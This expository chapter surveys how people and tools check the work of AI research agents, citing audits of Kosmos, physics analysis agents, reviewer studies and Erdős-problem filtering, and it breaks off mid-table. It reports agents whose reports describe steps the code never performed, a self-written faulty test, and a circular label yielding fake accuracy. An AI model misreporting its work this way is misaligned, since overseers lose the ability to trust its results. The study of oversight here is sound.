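A random choice can sometimes do as well as a pattern that looks impressive, so scientists use a null model to measure how often this happens. If an agent claims that five particular genes predict a response, the checker draws thousands of random sets of five genes and runs the same analysis on each. The share of random sets that predict the response at least as well is the empirical p-value.

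Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) used this method in *When AI Does Science* to audit three hypotheses that Kosmos had generated from public radiation biology data. One was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes before irradiation have a stronger response from p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. Across four cell lines the correlation was −0.40, so the lines with more active repair genes responded slightly less. Of 10,000 random five-gene sets, 75.6% gave a correlation at least as strong in either direction.

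Four cell lines can hardly refute this hypothesis, although Nusrat and Nusrat call it refuted. Four items can be ordered in 24 ways, and 18 of these (75%) give a correlation of at least 0.40, positive or negative. Even a perfect correlation in either direction would occur by chance in two of the 24, or 8%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The audit shows that Kosmos had no real evidence for the hypothesis, but it may still be true.

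The next hypothesis was that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, before irradiation would predict how strongly other genes respond in 16 breast cancer cell lines. Nusrat and Nusrat grouped the responding genes themselves and compared each candidate with 10,000 random genes. OGT had a correlation of 0.23 with the group that radiation suppresses, and 34.1% of random genes did at least as well. The only finding in the audit that clearly held up was for CDO1, which had a correlation of 0.70 with the group that radiation activates, and only 0.39% of random genes matched it.

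That result is weaker than it looks because Kosmos had access to the same data and may have searched many genes for a strong correlation before picking CDO1. With a Bonferroni correction, CDO1 would no longer be significant if Kosmos had considered 13 or more genes (0.05/13 ≈ 0.0038). When an idea comes from exploring data, Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) recommend in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* testing it on a separate dataset or correcting for the search. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they reused the data Kosmos had analysed, so CDO1 still needs a test on new cell lines.

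The last hypothesis was that the average activity of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer returns after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. In 248 patients, a one-unit higher score was associated with about 2.5 times the rate of recurrence. Many reviewers would find the ordinary p-value of 0.007 persuasive, but 37% of 5,000 random 12-gene scores had an effect at least as large. Nusrat and Nusrat think that many gene sets reflect how fast cells divide, which itself helps predict recurrence.

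Kosmos's genes beat all but 1.7% of the random sets on another measure, how well the score ranks patients by time to recurrence. Nusrat and Nusrat therefore judged the result uncertain. Kosmos's claim to have found a useful signature depends on the null-model test, which checks whether these 12 genes do better than 12 chosen at random. The ordinary p-value only tests whether the score is related to recurrence at all.

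### Known answers and intermediate results

Many wrong results break a rule that a scientist already knows. When Kosmos analysed the wiring of eight reconstructed nervous systems, some of its fitted curves implied that a typical neuron has less than one connection. The researchers excluded those fits when they compared Kosmos's values with published ones. That was reasonable for judging the remaining fits, but it left some of the method's failures out of the comparison. A checker should count impossible values as errors and find out why they occurred.

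Particle physicists systematically check analyses against known answers. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) built a system in which agents plan and carry out whole analyses of archived collision data. An analysis has to pass two kinds of test on simulations before a person approves using the full data. In a closure test, the agent applies its corrections to simulated collisions and checks that the results match the values used to create the simulation. In a signal-injection test, it adds an artificial signal of known strength and checks that the fit gives that strength. An automated reviewer also looks for impossible results, such as negative numbers of collisions or a detector efficiency above 100%.

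The tools used for checking need the same tests. In an analysis of the Higgs boson, an agent wrote a faulty measure of how well its model fitted the data, which returned a p-value of about 0.99 for every fit. When the model is right, a correct test gives p-values spread between 0 and 1, so many p-values near 1 are a warning sign. After the agent switched to a standard test, the p-value for the main fit was 0.065, a narrow pass.

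Scientists can find errors in intermediate results that they would miss in the final number. In *Agentic AI*, Badea, Maggi and colleagues (2026) directed agents step by step in measuring thrust, which describes how closely the particles from a collision line up along one axis. The data came from ALEPH, a detector at a former collider at CERN. The physicists compared the number of collisions left after each selection step with ALEPH's published numbers. They also plotted the directions of the particles and found an unexpected excess at one angle, which they traced to one part of the detector. They probably would not have noticed the excess from the final thrust values alone.

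Detectors blur what they measure, so the agents had to estimate the true distribution from the blurred one, a step called unfolding. To check the estimate, the physicists applied the blurring to it again and required the result to match the original measurements. This catches a faulty calculation but not a wrong description of the blurring, because both steps use the same description. The physicists also looked for sudden jumps between neighbouring uncertainty values and compared the final distribution with ALEPH's published one across 42 intervals.

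Moreno and colleagues compared nine of their agents' values with published measurements. Eight were within two standard deviations. The ninth, which describes the lifetime of the Z boson, was 3.4 standard deviations too low. In its notes, the agent traced the problem to an imperfect correction at some collision energies.

Agreement with a published result means little when the uncertainty is large. The agent measured the strength of the Higgs signal as 1.20 ± 1.13, against a published value of 1.01 ± 0.41. With an uncertainty that large, a result of zero, meaning no Higgs signal, would also have agreed with the published value. Badea and colleagues chose electron–positron collisions partly because their high precision makes mistakes easier to detect.

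Knowing the accepted value can also bias the search for errors. The agent's first fit to the real Higgs data gave 0.34 ± 1.20. It then found that it had assumed a rough figure for the main background, even though it had already measured it directly. Using the measurement moved the result to 1.20, close to the predicted value of 1.

The correction was justified, and it shifted the result by less than the uncertainty. But an analyst who looks for mistakes only when a result seems wrong will tend to move results towards the expected answer. To prevent this, physicists normally keep the real data hidden until they have settled on the method. A reviewer of the Higgs result should ask whether the agent would have found the same mistake if the first fit had given the expected value of 1.

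In a further check, the full statistical model from the Higgs analysis gave the same results when rebuilt in Combine, the standard software of the CMS experiment, which recorded the data. This confirms the fitting but not the agent's choice of which collisions to include.

Fewer of these checks are possible for new results. Another agent measured a map of how jets of particles split. Apparently nobody had published such a map for electron–positron collisions, so there was no earlier value to compare it with. Only one set of simulated collisions included the full detector, so the agent could not repeat its correction with a different simulation. Moreno and colleagues therefore present the map as a candidate measurement for others to verify.

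### When checking takes as much work as the research

Grosso and colleagues argue that as analyses become more complex, verifying an agent's work becomes as hard as doing it by hand. Physics has no equivalent of a proof checker, and errors sometimes become clear only in hindsight. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) gives an example from the AI Scientist, an automated research system. Independent evaluators spent hours going through its code and logs to work out what one experiment had actually optimised, which took almost as much effort as the original research.

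*From Fluent to Verifiable* proposes that a research agent counts as auditable only if verifying a claim takes far less effort than producing it. Reviewers should need only the agent's output, the provenance record and the cited sources, and the agent fails if they have to rerun its experiments. But redoing the work is also one of the best ways to catch a wrong procedure. In the Kosmos study, an expert reanalysed the mouse data and found that a reported correlation was not significant. Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values of some of the animals, and a perfect link to the code would have led a reviewer to the same mixed-up values.

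Kosmos's own figures suggest that repeating all of its work is often unnecessary. Mitchener and colleagues estimate that a scientist needs two hours for one data analysis and 15 minutes to read a paper. An average run includes 166 analyses and 1,500 papers, or about 707 hours of work. But a final report has three or four narratives, each based on eight or nine agent runs. If all of those were data analyses, redoing them would take 48 to 72 hours, at most about a tenth of the total but still at least four times as long as the 12 hours Kosmos needs. This estimate also leaves out the harder task of deciding whether Kosmos chose the right analyses.

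Checkers can save more time by focusing on the steps that could make the answer wrong. Grosso and colleagues point out that some poor choices only make a study less sensitive. If a program finds 60% of the relevant particle jets instead of 80%, physicists need more data, but their conclusion is still valid as long as they account for the 60% rate. If the program performs differently on real and simulated collisions, the conclusion may be wrong. An expert who understands the analysis is needed to tell these cases apart.

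Moreno and colleagues do not expect automated review to remove the need for this work. They suggest that physics collaborations could require an independent reimplementation of the key results in any analysis written largely by agents. In their view, a convincing analysis with a subtle error is arguably more dangerous than no analysis, because people will trust it.

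## How reliable human reviewers are

Human reviewers, like automated checks, accept some wrong results and reject some correct ones. Measuring how often they make each error requires knowing which results are correct, and in ordinary research nobody knows this. Experimenters get around the problem by giving people work with known errors, either planted or found beforehand. The catch rate is the share of these errors that a reviewer finds. The reviewer success rate is the share of reviewed results that end up correct. The two rates differ because a reviewer who finds an error may still fail to fix it.

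### Agreement between reviewers

Without an answer key, researchers often report how often two reviewers agree, but the raw percentage can mislead. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 claims and each accepts 90. They both accept 84 and both reject four, so they agree on 88. Two people who each accepted 90% of the claims at random would still agree on about 82 (81 joint acceptances and one joint rejection). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

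κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

The two reviewers achieved only a third of the possible improvement over chance.

For rating scales, a weighted kappa gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals analyse data with an AI agent. Two of the researchers rated, on a five-point scale, how much of the decision-making each person had kept. Their ratings matched exactly for only half the participants but never differed by more than one point, and the weighted kappa was 0.65.

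Disagreement shows that somebody is wrong. If two reviewers give opposite verdicts on a claim, one of them has made a mistake. The 12 disagreements in the example mean at least 12 wrong verdicts out of 200, an average error rate of 6% or more. Agreement sets no upper limit on the error rate, because both reviewers can make the same mistake. Ma and colleagues also had the 20 professionals review an analysis with planted defects, and all 20 missed the same two. They agreed perfectly about those two and were all wrong. (Kappa is undefined in such a case, because chance agreement is also 100% and the formula divides zero by zero.)

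Answer keys based on human review can omit errors that the reviewers missed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests proof-checking methods on 16 AI-written proofs that two or three mathematicians each had refereed. The referees found 24 distinct errors in 13 of the proofs, and these errors serve as the answer key. If a method found an error that all of a proof's referees had missed, it would be marked down for a false alarm.

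### Appropriate reliance

A reviewer relies on an agent appropriately by accepting its output when it is correct and overriding it when it is wrong. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) points out that this requires people to distinguish correct output from wrong output. Someone who accepts everything from a good agent will usually be right but is not relying on it appropriately. Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. Reviewers can also over-rely on an agent when they lack the time or knowledge to find evidence of an error.

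*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measured how often people adopted an AI model's suggestions on questions where the model had low confidence in its answer. People adopted 77% of correct suggestions and 61% of incorrect ones, so a person's acceptance raised the odds that a suggestion was correct by only about 26%.

But the 61% overstates the harm. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its suggestions were no less accurate than people who worked alone, so many of them would probably have been wrong anyway. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts over-reliance only when people do worse with the AI's help than without it.

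A log of approvals cannot show whether reliance is appropriate. If *p* is the share of correct results, *a* the rate of false acceptance and *r* the rate of false rejection, the share of results that a reviewer approves is

*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

A review log records only how many results the reviewer approved. That total depends on three unknowns: how many of the agent's results are correct, how often the reviewer approves correct results, and how often the reviewer approves wrong ones. Many combinations of the three can produce the same total. Suppose the log shows 95 approvals out of 100 results. The agent may have produced 95 correct results, and the reviewer may have judged all 100 correctly. Or the agent may have produced 80 correct results and the reviewer may have approved 95% of everything without reading it, in which case about 19 of the approved results are wrong.

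Rejections can fall over time because the agent improves or because the reviewer stops paying attention, so a falling rejection rate is weak evidence of how reliable the reviewer is. Time spent reading is not much better. In the study by Ma and colleagues, two participants kept reading the agent's output closely, one of them line by line, but both submitted work that scored only 38% for validity.

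### What reviewers caught in experiments

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested how well researchers check published social science. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a study's main results and look for coding errors, some of which the organisers already knew about. Some teams worked without AI, and some could use ChatGPT freely. AI-led teams had to pass everything through ChatGPT and could not read the article, data or code themselves.

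| | People only | People with ChatGPT | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

A major error is one that could affect the study's claims, such as a wrongly defined outcome variable. Teams without AI found more than twice as many major errors as teams with ChatGPT, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). The differences in minor errors could be due to chance.

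The evidence is mixed for one explanation, that people checked less carefully once they had ChatGPT. Among the teams with ChatGPT, those that used it more tended to find more errors, although these differences could be due to chance. The advantage of working without AI may come largely from the subgroup of teams that used the statistics program Stata and found more major errors than any other group. The ChatGPT versions date from 2024, so the AI-led results are weak evidence about current agents.

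Software reviewers showed a similar pattern in a controlled study described in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026). Expert developers who reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews found more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones, and they saved no time. In both settings, the AI may have drawn people's attention to minor faults.

Ma and colleagues provide the most detailed record of what reviewers miss. Their 20 participants were data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers at one technology company. In 30 minutes, without AI, they reviewed a plan and a finished notebook for an analysis of how employees' use of an AI assistant relates to how they collaborate. The researchers had planted eight defects:

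| Planted defect | Caught by (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Removed people who never used the assistant, the needed comparison group | 14 |
| Measured adoption in only one way | 12 |
| Compared employees only by organisation | 12 |
| Used a bar chart of correlations as the main figure for decision-makers | 8 |
| Treated any correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion | 5 |
| Scaled a chart so that near-zero correlations looked very different | 3 |
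| Described a data-cleaning step that the code did not perform | 0 |
| Never stated that the correlations were close to zero | 0 |

The average reviewer caught 2.7 of the eight errors, or 34%. A careful reader could find the first five in the text itself, and reviewers caught these 51% of the time. Finding the last three required comparing a claim with the code or output behind it, and reviewers caught these 5% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair because the first five appeared in both documents, which gave reviewers two chances to catch them. In the notebook alone, reviewers caught those five 28% of the time, still far more than 5%.

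Fei and colleagues found that research agents' reports often describe something the code does not do. None of the 20 reviewers caught the planted example of such a mismatch. That study is small, only some participants were experts in data analysis, and one researcher did the grading. It still suggests that reading a report, even alongside its code, is a poor way to find these mismatches unless the reviewer sets out to compare the two.

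The same participants had earlier spent 30 minutes with an agent building a model to predict which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left, so the agent tended to invent a label from measures such as working hours. It then used the same measures to predict the label, which gave a meaningless accuracy above 90%. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 had this fault in their notebooks, and none of them noticed it.

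Reviewers miss errors in proofs, but the available evidence doesn't show how often. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking system called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints released by OpenAI. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, which outside experts confirmed. The preprints' main conclusions still held. Nobody reported how many errors the internal review caught before release, so the share it catches is unknown.

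Reviewers of proofs also raise false alarms. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. One assessment reported an apparent error that arose because a line over a symbol was lost when someone extracted the text from a PDF. The reviewer's objection was withdrawn after a check against the typeset source. Without access to the source, people might still think a correct proof was wrong.

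Ordinary peer review gives a rough standard for comparison. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged possible mistakes in 60 published papers on AI. Human researchers confirmed 263 of these mistakes, more than four per paper, and judged 86 of them to be more substantive. The papers' authors and referees had missed all 263. A human reviewer who misses errors in an agent's report may therefore be doing no worse than the reviewers of human work.

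### Expertise, time and explanations

Expertise seems to help reviewers, but only when they use it. Ma and colleagues classed eight of their 20 participants as experts, based on self-rated experience and skill. After the modelling task, experts correctly answered 51% of the questions about what had been built, compared with 22% for novices. Only two people recognised the circular label as a problem, and both were data scientists. However, three of the eight experts scored zero, including one who had given the work to several subagents and ran out of time before reading the result. Of those who trained a model, four of six experts and seven of nine novices ended up with the circular label, a difference too small to mean much.

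Participants who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their finished work (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no better. Because confidence was a poor guide to quality, a reviewer's statement that a result looks sound is weak evidence unless the reviewer can say what they checked.

There is less direct evidence on time pressure. All participants had the same 30 minutes, so the study cannot show how many more errors they would have caught with more time. It does show a trade-off between understanding the analysis and finishing the work. People who understood their analysis well completed only 30% of the required work on average, while those who understood it poorly completed 76%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide that grades the evidence for its own advice, bases its warning about time pressure on an experiment in pathology. Rushed reviewers of research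 probably miss more errors too, but the size of the effect is unknown.

Explanations can increase overreliance on AI. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) summarises earlier studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's predictions, right or wrong. A reader may assume the AI is competent because it gave an explanation, instead of checking what the explanation says.

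Jain and colleagues tested how different parts of an AI fact-checker's output affect people's judgments. They asked online workers whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate, and showed different groups different parts of the output. Workers without help correctly judged 69.3% of the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence.

Showing workers only the search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy to 73.3%. The gain came from sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly, where accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. The workers couldn't see the fact-checker's verdicts. On sentences it had judged incorrectly, their accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

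Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised workers' accuracy to as much as 86% when the verdict was right. But when the verdict was wrong, workers did significantly worse than those with no help, and overall there was no measurable improvement. This suggests that a reviewer of a research agent should look at the sources and output files before reading the agent's argument for its conclusion. However, the workers were not specialists, and judging one sentence is much simpler than judging an analysis.

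### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents makes reviewers worse at it over time, and describes several ways this could happen.

One reason human reviewers can be unreliable is approval fatigue. When an agent keeps asking for permission and nearly every request is harmless, its user gets into the habit of clicking "approve". After dozens of requests, the user stops reading them.

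Reviewers can also lose situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what a system is doing and why. A reviewer who only approves steps doesn't learn which choices matter, as they would by analysing the data themselves, and has little reason to look closely when the agent usually works well. The lake ecologist might approve 40 steps in an afternoon and forget that the third one defined the bloom as the yearly peak.

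Over time, people may also lose the skill needed to check results. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because operators of automated plants got less practice but still had to take over in the hardest cases. An ecologist who stops analysing lake data may no longer notice that an August "spring bloom" is odd. Researchers who start out with agents may never learn the skill.

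The position paper draws on earlier research and includes no new experiment. Its best-supported claim is that people often review machines poorly. One of its sources, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers about how they oversee coding agents. Some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. They were aiming for efficient rather than perfect oversight. The interviews document shortcuts but do not measure how many errors got through, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the interviewers.

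Mitchell and colleagues infer that overseeing agents for months makes a person worse at catching errors. They base this on developers' own accounts of losing focus, research on other kinds of automation, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with language models. They report no direct test, which would follow reviewers for months, measure their catch rates repeatedly, and compare them with similar people who kept doing the work themselves. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls the step from Bainbridge's work on industrial plants to code review "analogical". *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which surveyed developers about AI-written code, still lists automation bias, fatigue and skill among the topics that need controlled studies.

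Some evidence suggests instead that checking can build skill at first. In the fact-checking experiments, workers without help judged 75.1% of sentences correctly in the first round and 82.7% in a later round, when the same pool of workers had had more practice, though less accurate workers may have dropped out in between. The workers were learning a new task in sessions of a few hours at most, so the result doesn't show whether an experienced scientist keeps that skill over years of reviewing.

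Mitchell and colleagues answer three alternative views. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The difference between agents and search engines is real, but it does not show that people cannot adapt, and the improvement among the fact-checkers gives the first view some support.

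Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with a second view, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. But they argue that explanations can mislead, and that no interface can prevent the fatigue of a long session. The fact-checking results support their point about explanations.

Research would still need human oversight even if AI systems reliably did what people want, because an agent that does its best to help the ecologist can still choose the wrong definition of a bloom. Others hold that oversight will become unnecessary at that point. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated. They add that people tend to rate fluent, confident output highly, which makes those ratings a poor substitute for checking.

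### How well the remedies work

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output and treating misses as a sign that the reviewer needs a break or retraining. Unlike approval logs, this measures the catch rate directly, but the estimate is rough unless there are many planted errors. For example, a reviewer who catches 12 of 20 has an estimated catch rate of 60%, with a 95% interval of 39–78%.

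The planted errors also have to resemble the agent's real ones. In Ma and colleagues' study, the catch rate ranged from zero to 70% depending on the defect, so a test using only the easier kinds would greatly overstate reviewers' reliability. Brodeur and colleagues avoided this problem by using real errors they had previously found in published studies. A laboratory could do the same with mistakes from its own agents' past work. Planting errors measures reviewers' attention, but these experiments did not test whether it also improves attention.

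Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the agent's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested it more recently in *EduPanel*, though on teaching videos. Twelve experts scored 12 videos on a five-point scale, then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons and could revise their own. The researchers had altered 34 of the AI's scores. They counted 26 as planted errors and excluded the other eight because the experts' consensus was unclear or the video alone was not enough to determine the right score.

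The experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's scores. They also rated how much they agreed with each AI score, and these ratings showed that they could often spot bad advice, but far from always. In a random pair of one planted error and one sound score, the planted error would have the lower agreement rating about 77% of the time, compared with 50% if the experts were guessing.

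The study had no group that saw the AI's scores first, so it cannot show that judging first made the difference. Part of the improvement may also come from taking a second look. The person who set the reference scores had seen the AI's comments, which could make the revised scores look more accurate. For research, the closest equivalent to judging first is a blind replication, which takes much longer than scoring a video.

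The evidence for adding a second independent reviewer is better. In Ma and colleagues' results, one reviewer caught an average of 2.7 of the eight defects, while two would have caught 4.0, averaged over all possible pairs of the 20 reviewers. The gain is large because reviewers noticed different defects. But all 20 together caught only six, so more reviewers of the same kind would not have found the other two. Pooling reviewers' objections also brings in more false alarms, which someone then has to sort out.

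Majority voting helps less than it would if reviewers made unrelated mistakes. In the first fact-checking round, taking the majority verdict of about five workers raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. If their errors had been independent, the majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time, so some sentences evidently misled most of the workers who read them.

Automated reviewers show a similar pattern. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. One of the two defects that all 20 human reviewers missed was also an omission, the failure to state that the correlations were close to zero. A second reviewer may therefore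 be more useful if given a list of what the report should contain instead of the same instructions as the first.

Rotation has the least support. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it, to limit fatigue and keep skills fresh. They describe no trial of this with people who review research. Doing some analyses without AI would at least give reviewers practice, but moving often between projects could leave them less familiar with each dataset and so less able to notice odd results.

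Tests of clearer records of an agent's steps have had disappointing results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. In the first, people used the standard record, a long list of steps with summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had guessed the price for a child. Three people noticed the guess, but none of them got the right answer.

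The second study compared different summaries of the agent's work. People recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although they took longer with the list. Those who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The questions also differed between summaries, so differences in their difficulty may explain part of the gap. But the list might work better because it includes assumptions that a flowchart can leave out. In the lake project, a flowchart would show a sensible-looking step called "find bloom dates", while a list of assumptions would show that the agent took the bloom to be the highest value of the year.

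For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18 standard deviations). With so few participants, a moderate gain or loss in accuracy remains possible. Among people who missed an error, those using the new interface were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than those using the old one.

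## Dividing the checking between people and machines

People and automated checks miss different errors, so research teams often combine them. A machine can discard most of an agent's answers and leave the rest to experts. People can approve the assumptions behind a result while a machine checks the reasoning built on them. Or people can test a tool thoroughly once and then accept its results without checking each one.

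### Machines filter and experts judge

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unproven conjectures. A website run by Thomas Bloom lists more than 1,100 of his problems and marks each as open or solved. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe how they gave the 700 problems then marked open to Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, in December 2025. They could not have read 700 answers, so they checked them in stages:

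1. A model judge inside Aletheia assessed each answer and passed 212 as potentially correct.
2. A team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, screened the 212 quickly, accepting that some of their verdicts would be wrong. They kept 27.
3. Specialists examined the 27 closely. When a proof was right but might not be new, they asked outside experts.

Twelve of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question itself was open-ended. The other 200 came out as follows:

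| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not on the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct on the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The model judge passed more than two flawed answers for every technically correct one. Even if it rejected no useful answers, it raised their share only from about 2% (13 of 700) to about 6% (13 of 212). But it spared people from reading the other 488 answers.

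Aletheia answered the wrong question 50 times, mostly because nobody had told it the website's conventions. It often gave a technical term a different but valid meaning, which frequently made the problem trivial. Only 27 answers reached the specialists, so the quick screening must have removed at least 36 of the 63 technically correct ones, probably because the screeners could see that they answered the wrong question.

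Other cases needed much more knowledge to check. Aletheia gave a solution to problem 75, a question about infinite graphs, as stated on the website. The website had copied the problem accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts then noticed that Erdős had left out a condition on the number of vertices, so the published problem was not the one he meant. The solution also contained an invalid step, which the mathematicians repaired by adding an assumption, and its result was essentially already in a 1982 paper.

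The longest step, ahead of checking the proofs, was finding out whether the literature already contained a solution and whether the answer addressed the intended problem. This search reduced the number of seemingly new solutions from nine to five because it turned up earlier work, not mistakes in the proofs. Of the other eight correct answers, five pointed to solutions that were already in print. In the remaining three, Aletheia had found its own solution, and people later discovered an older one. A 1981 paper had settled one of these problems in an offhand remark, apparently without its writers realising it.

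The team searched the agent's logs for signs that it had copied these three solutions and found none. But the model could still have reproduced solutions it absorbed during training, in ways the logs cannot show. Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism" and treat five as an upper limit on the number of new solutions. They also judge that none of the five would merit a research paper by itself.

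Nobody reviewed the 488 answers that the model judge rejected, so its rate of false rejection is unknown. If 2% of them were correct on the intended question, the judge rejected about ten good answers, nearly as many as the study found. Reviewing a random sample would give a rough estimate of the rate. If reviewers checked 50 of the rejected answers and found them all wrong, up to about 6% of the 488, or nearly 30 answers, could still be correct.

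The process may have missed some correct answers. By the time the study appeared, other teams using language models had solved six problems from the same website that are not among the 13. But Aletheia may have failed to solve those six, in which case the filter correctly rejected its answers.

### What changed when a proof checker became the filter

AI has since solved much harder Erdős problems. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the famous unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) then tested five models on 68 conjectures that Bloom considered among the hardest and most interesting still open in August 2026. With one attempt per conjecture and a budget of $300 each, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other models resolved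 none. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five. One of the five results disproved a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem".

These models had to write their proofs in Lean, so a proof checker replaced the model judge as the filter. Nobody had to read the failed attempts, and every accepted proof was correct. The disadvantage is more false rejections, because a model may find a correct argument but use up its budget before translating it into Lean. This is especially likely if the argument relies on a standard result missing from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

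People also have to check that the formal statement given to a proof checker matches the intended problem. Bloom reviewed each of the 18 formal statements that the project had to produce itself, and for the others he chose the version that best represented the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom show what can happen without this review, using an earlier project that ran an agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. One problem used the word "density", which has several technical meanings. The agent disproved the conjecture under one meaning and proved it under another, while a third version remains open.

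In medicine, a laboratory can do the final check. Google's Co-Scientist, an agent system that proposes and ranks hypotheses, ranked existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Oncologists then chose some of the candidates, and a laboratory tested those on leukaemia cells. The laboratory received only drugs that had passed the earlier stages, so it could not discover that a low-ranked drug would have worked. A drug that kills leukaemia cells in a dish may still fail in patients.

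### People approve the premises and a machine checks the reasoning

Outside mathematics, a result depends on assumptions about the world, which a proof checker such as Lean cannot judge. The system in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* therefore has a person check the assumptions and Lean check the reasoning.

The researcher asks a question in ordinary language. The agent builds a mathematical model, separates the facts it was given from the assumptions it added, and writes a Lean proof that its answer follows from both. If Lean rejects the proof, the agent revises it. Once the proof passes, the system extracts its assumptions and conclusions and shows them to the researcher as Lean code. The researcher either approves them or sends them back with comments, in which case the agent starts another round.

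One test question was about a box of 50 balls, each black or white. Someone has drawn ten balls without returning any, and all were black. Across similar boxes, the share of black balls has a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. What is the probability that the next ball is black?

The answer depends on how the number of black balls varies from box to box, which the question does not specify. Many patterns have the same mean and standard deviation. Both agents in the test assumed a beta-binomial distribution, a common choice with two parameters, *a* and *b*. The mean share of black balls is then *μ* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), and for boxes of 50 the variance of the share is

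*μ*(1 − *μ*)(*a* + *b* + 50) / (50(*a* + *b* + 1))

Setting the mean to 0.75 and the variance to 0.1² gives *a* = 21.3 and *b* = 7.1. Under this assumption, knowing about the other boxes is equivalent to having already seen 21.3 black balls and 7.1 white ones. The ten black draws are added to these, so the probability that the next ball is black is

(21.3 + 10) / (21.3 + 7.1 + 10) = 313/384 ≈ 81.5%

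Both agents reached this answer. But suppose that out of every 24 boxes, seven contain 30 black balls, 15 contain 40 and two contain 45. The mean and standard deviation are the same, yet the probability is now about 79%. Lean would accept a correct proof of either answer. Choosing between them requires knowing something about how the boxes were filled.

The other three questions were how many fish live in an unstudied lake, when to add salt to water so that it boils soonest, and how long a cup of coffee takes to cool from 90 °C to 60 °C. Two agents, one running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the other GPT-6.1 Sol, answered each question separately:

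| Question | Model | Lean checks | Human reviews | Lines of proof | Lines for a person to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
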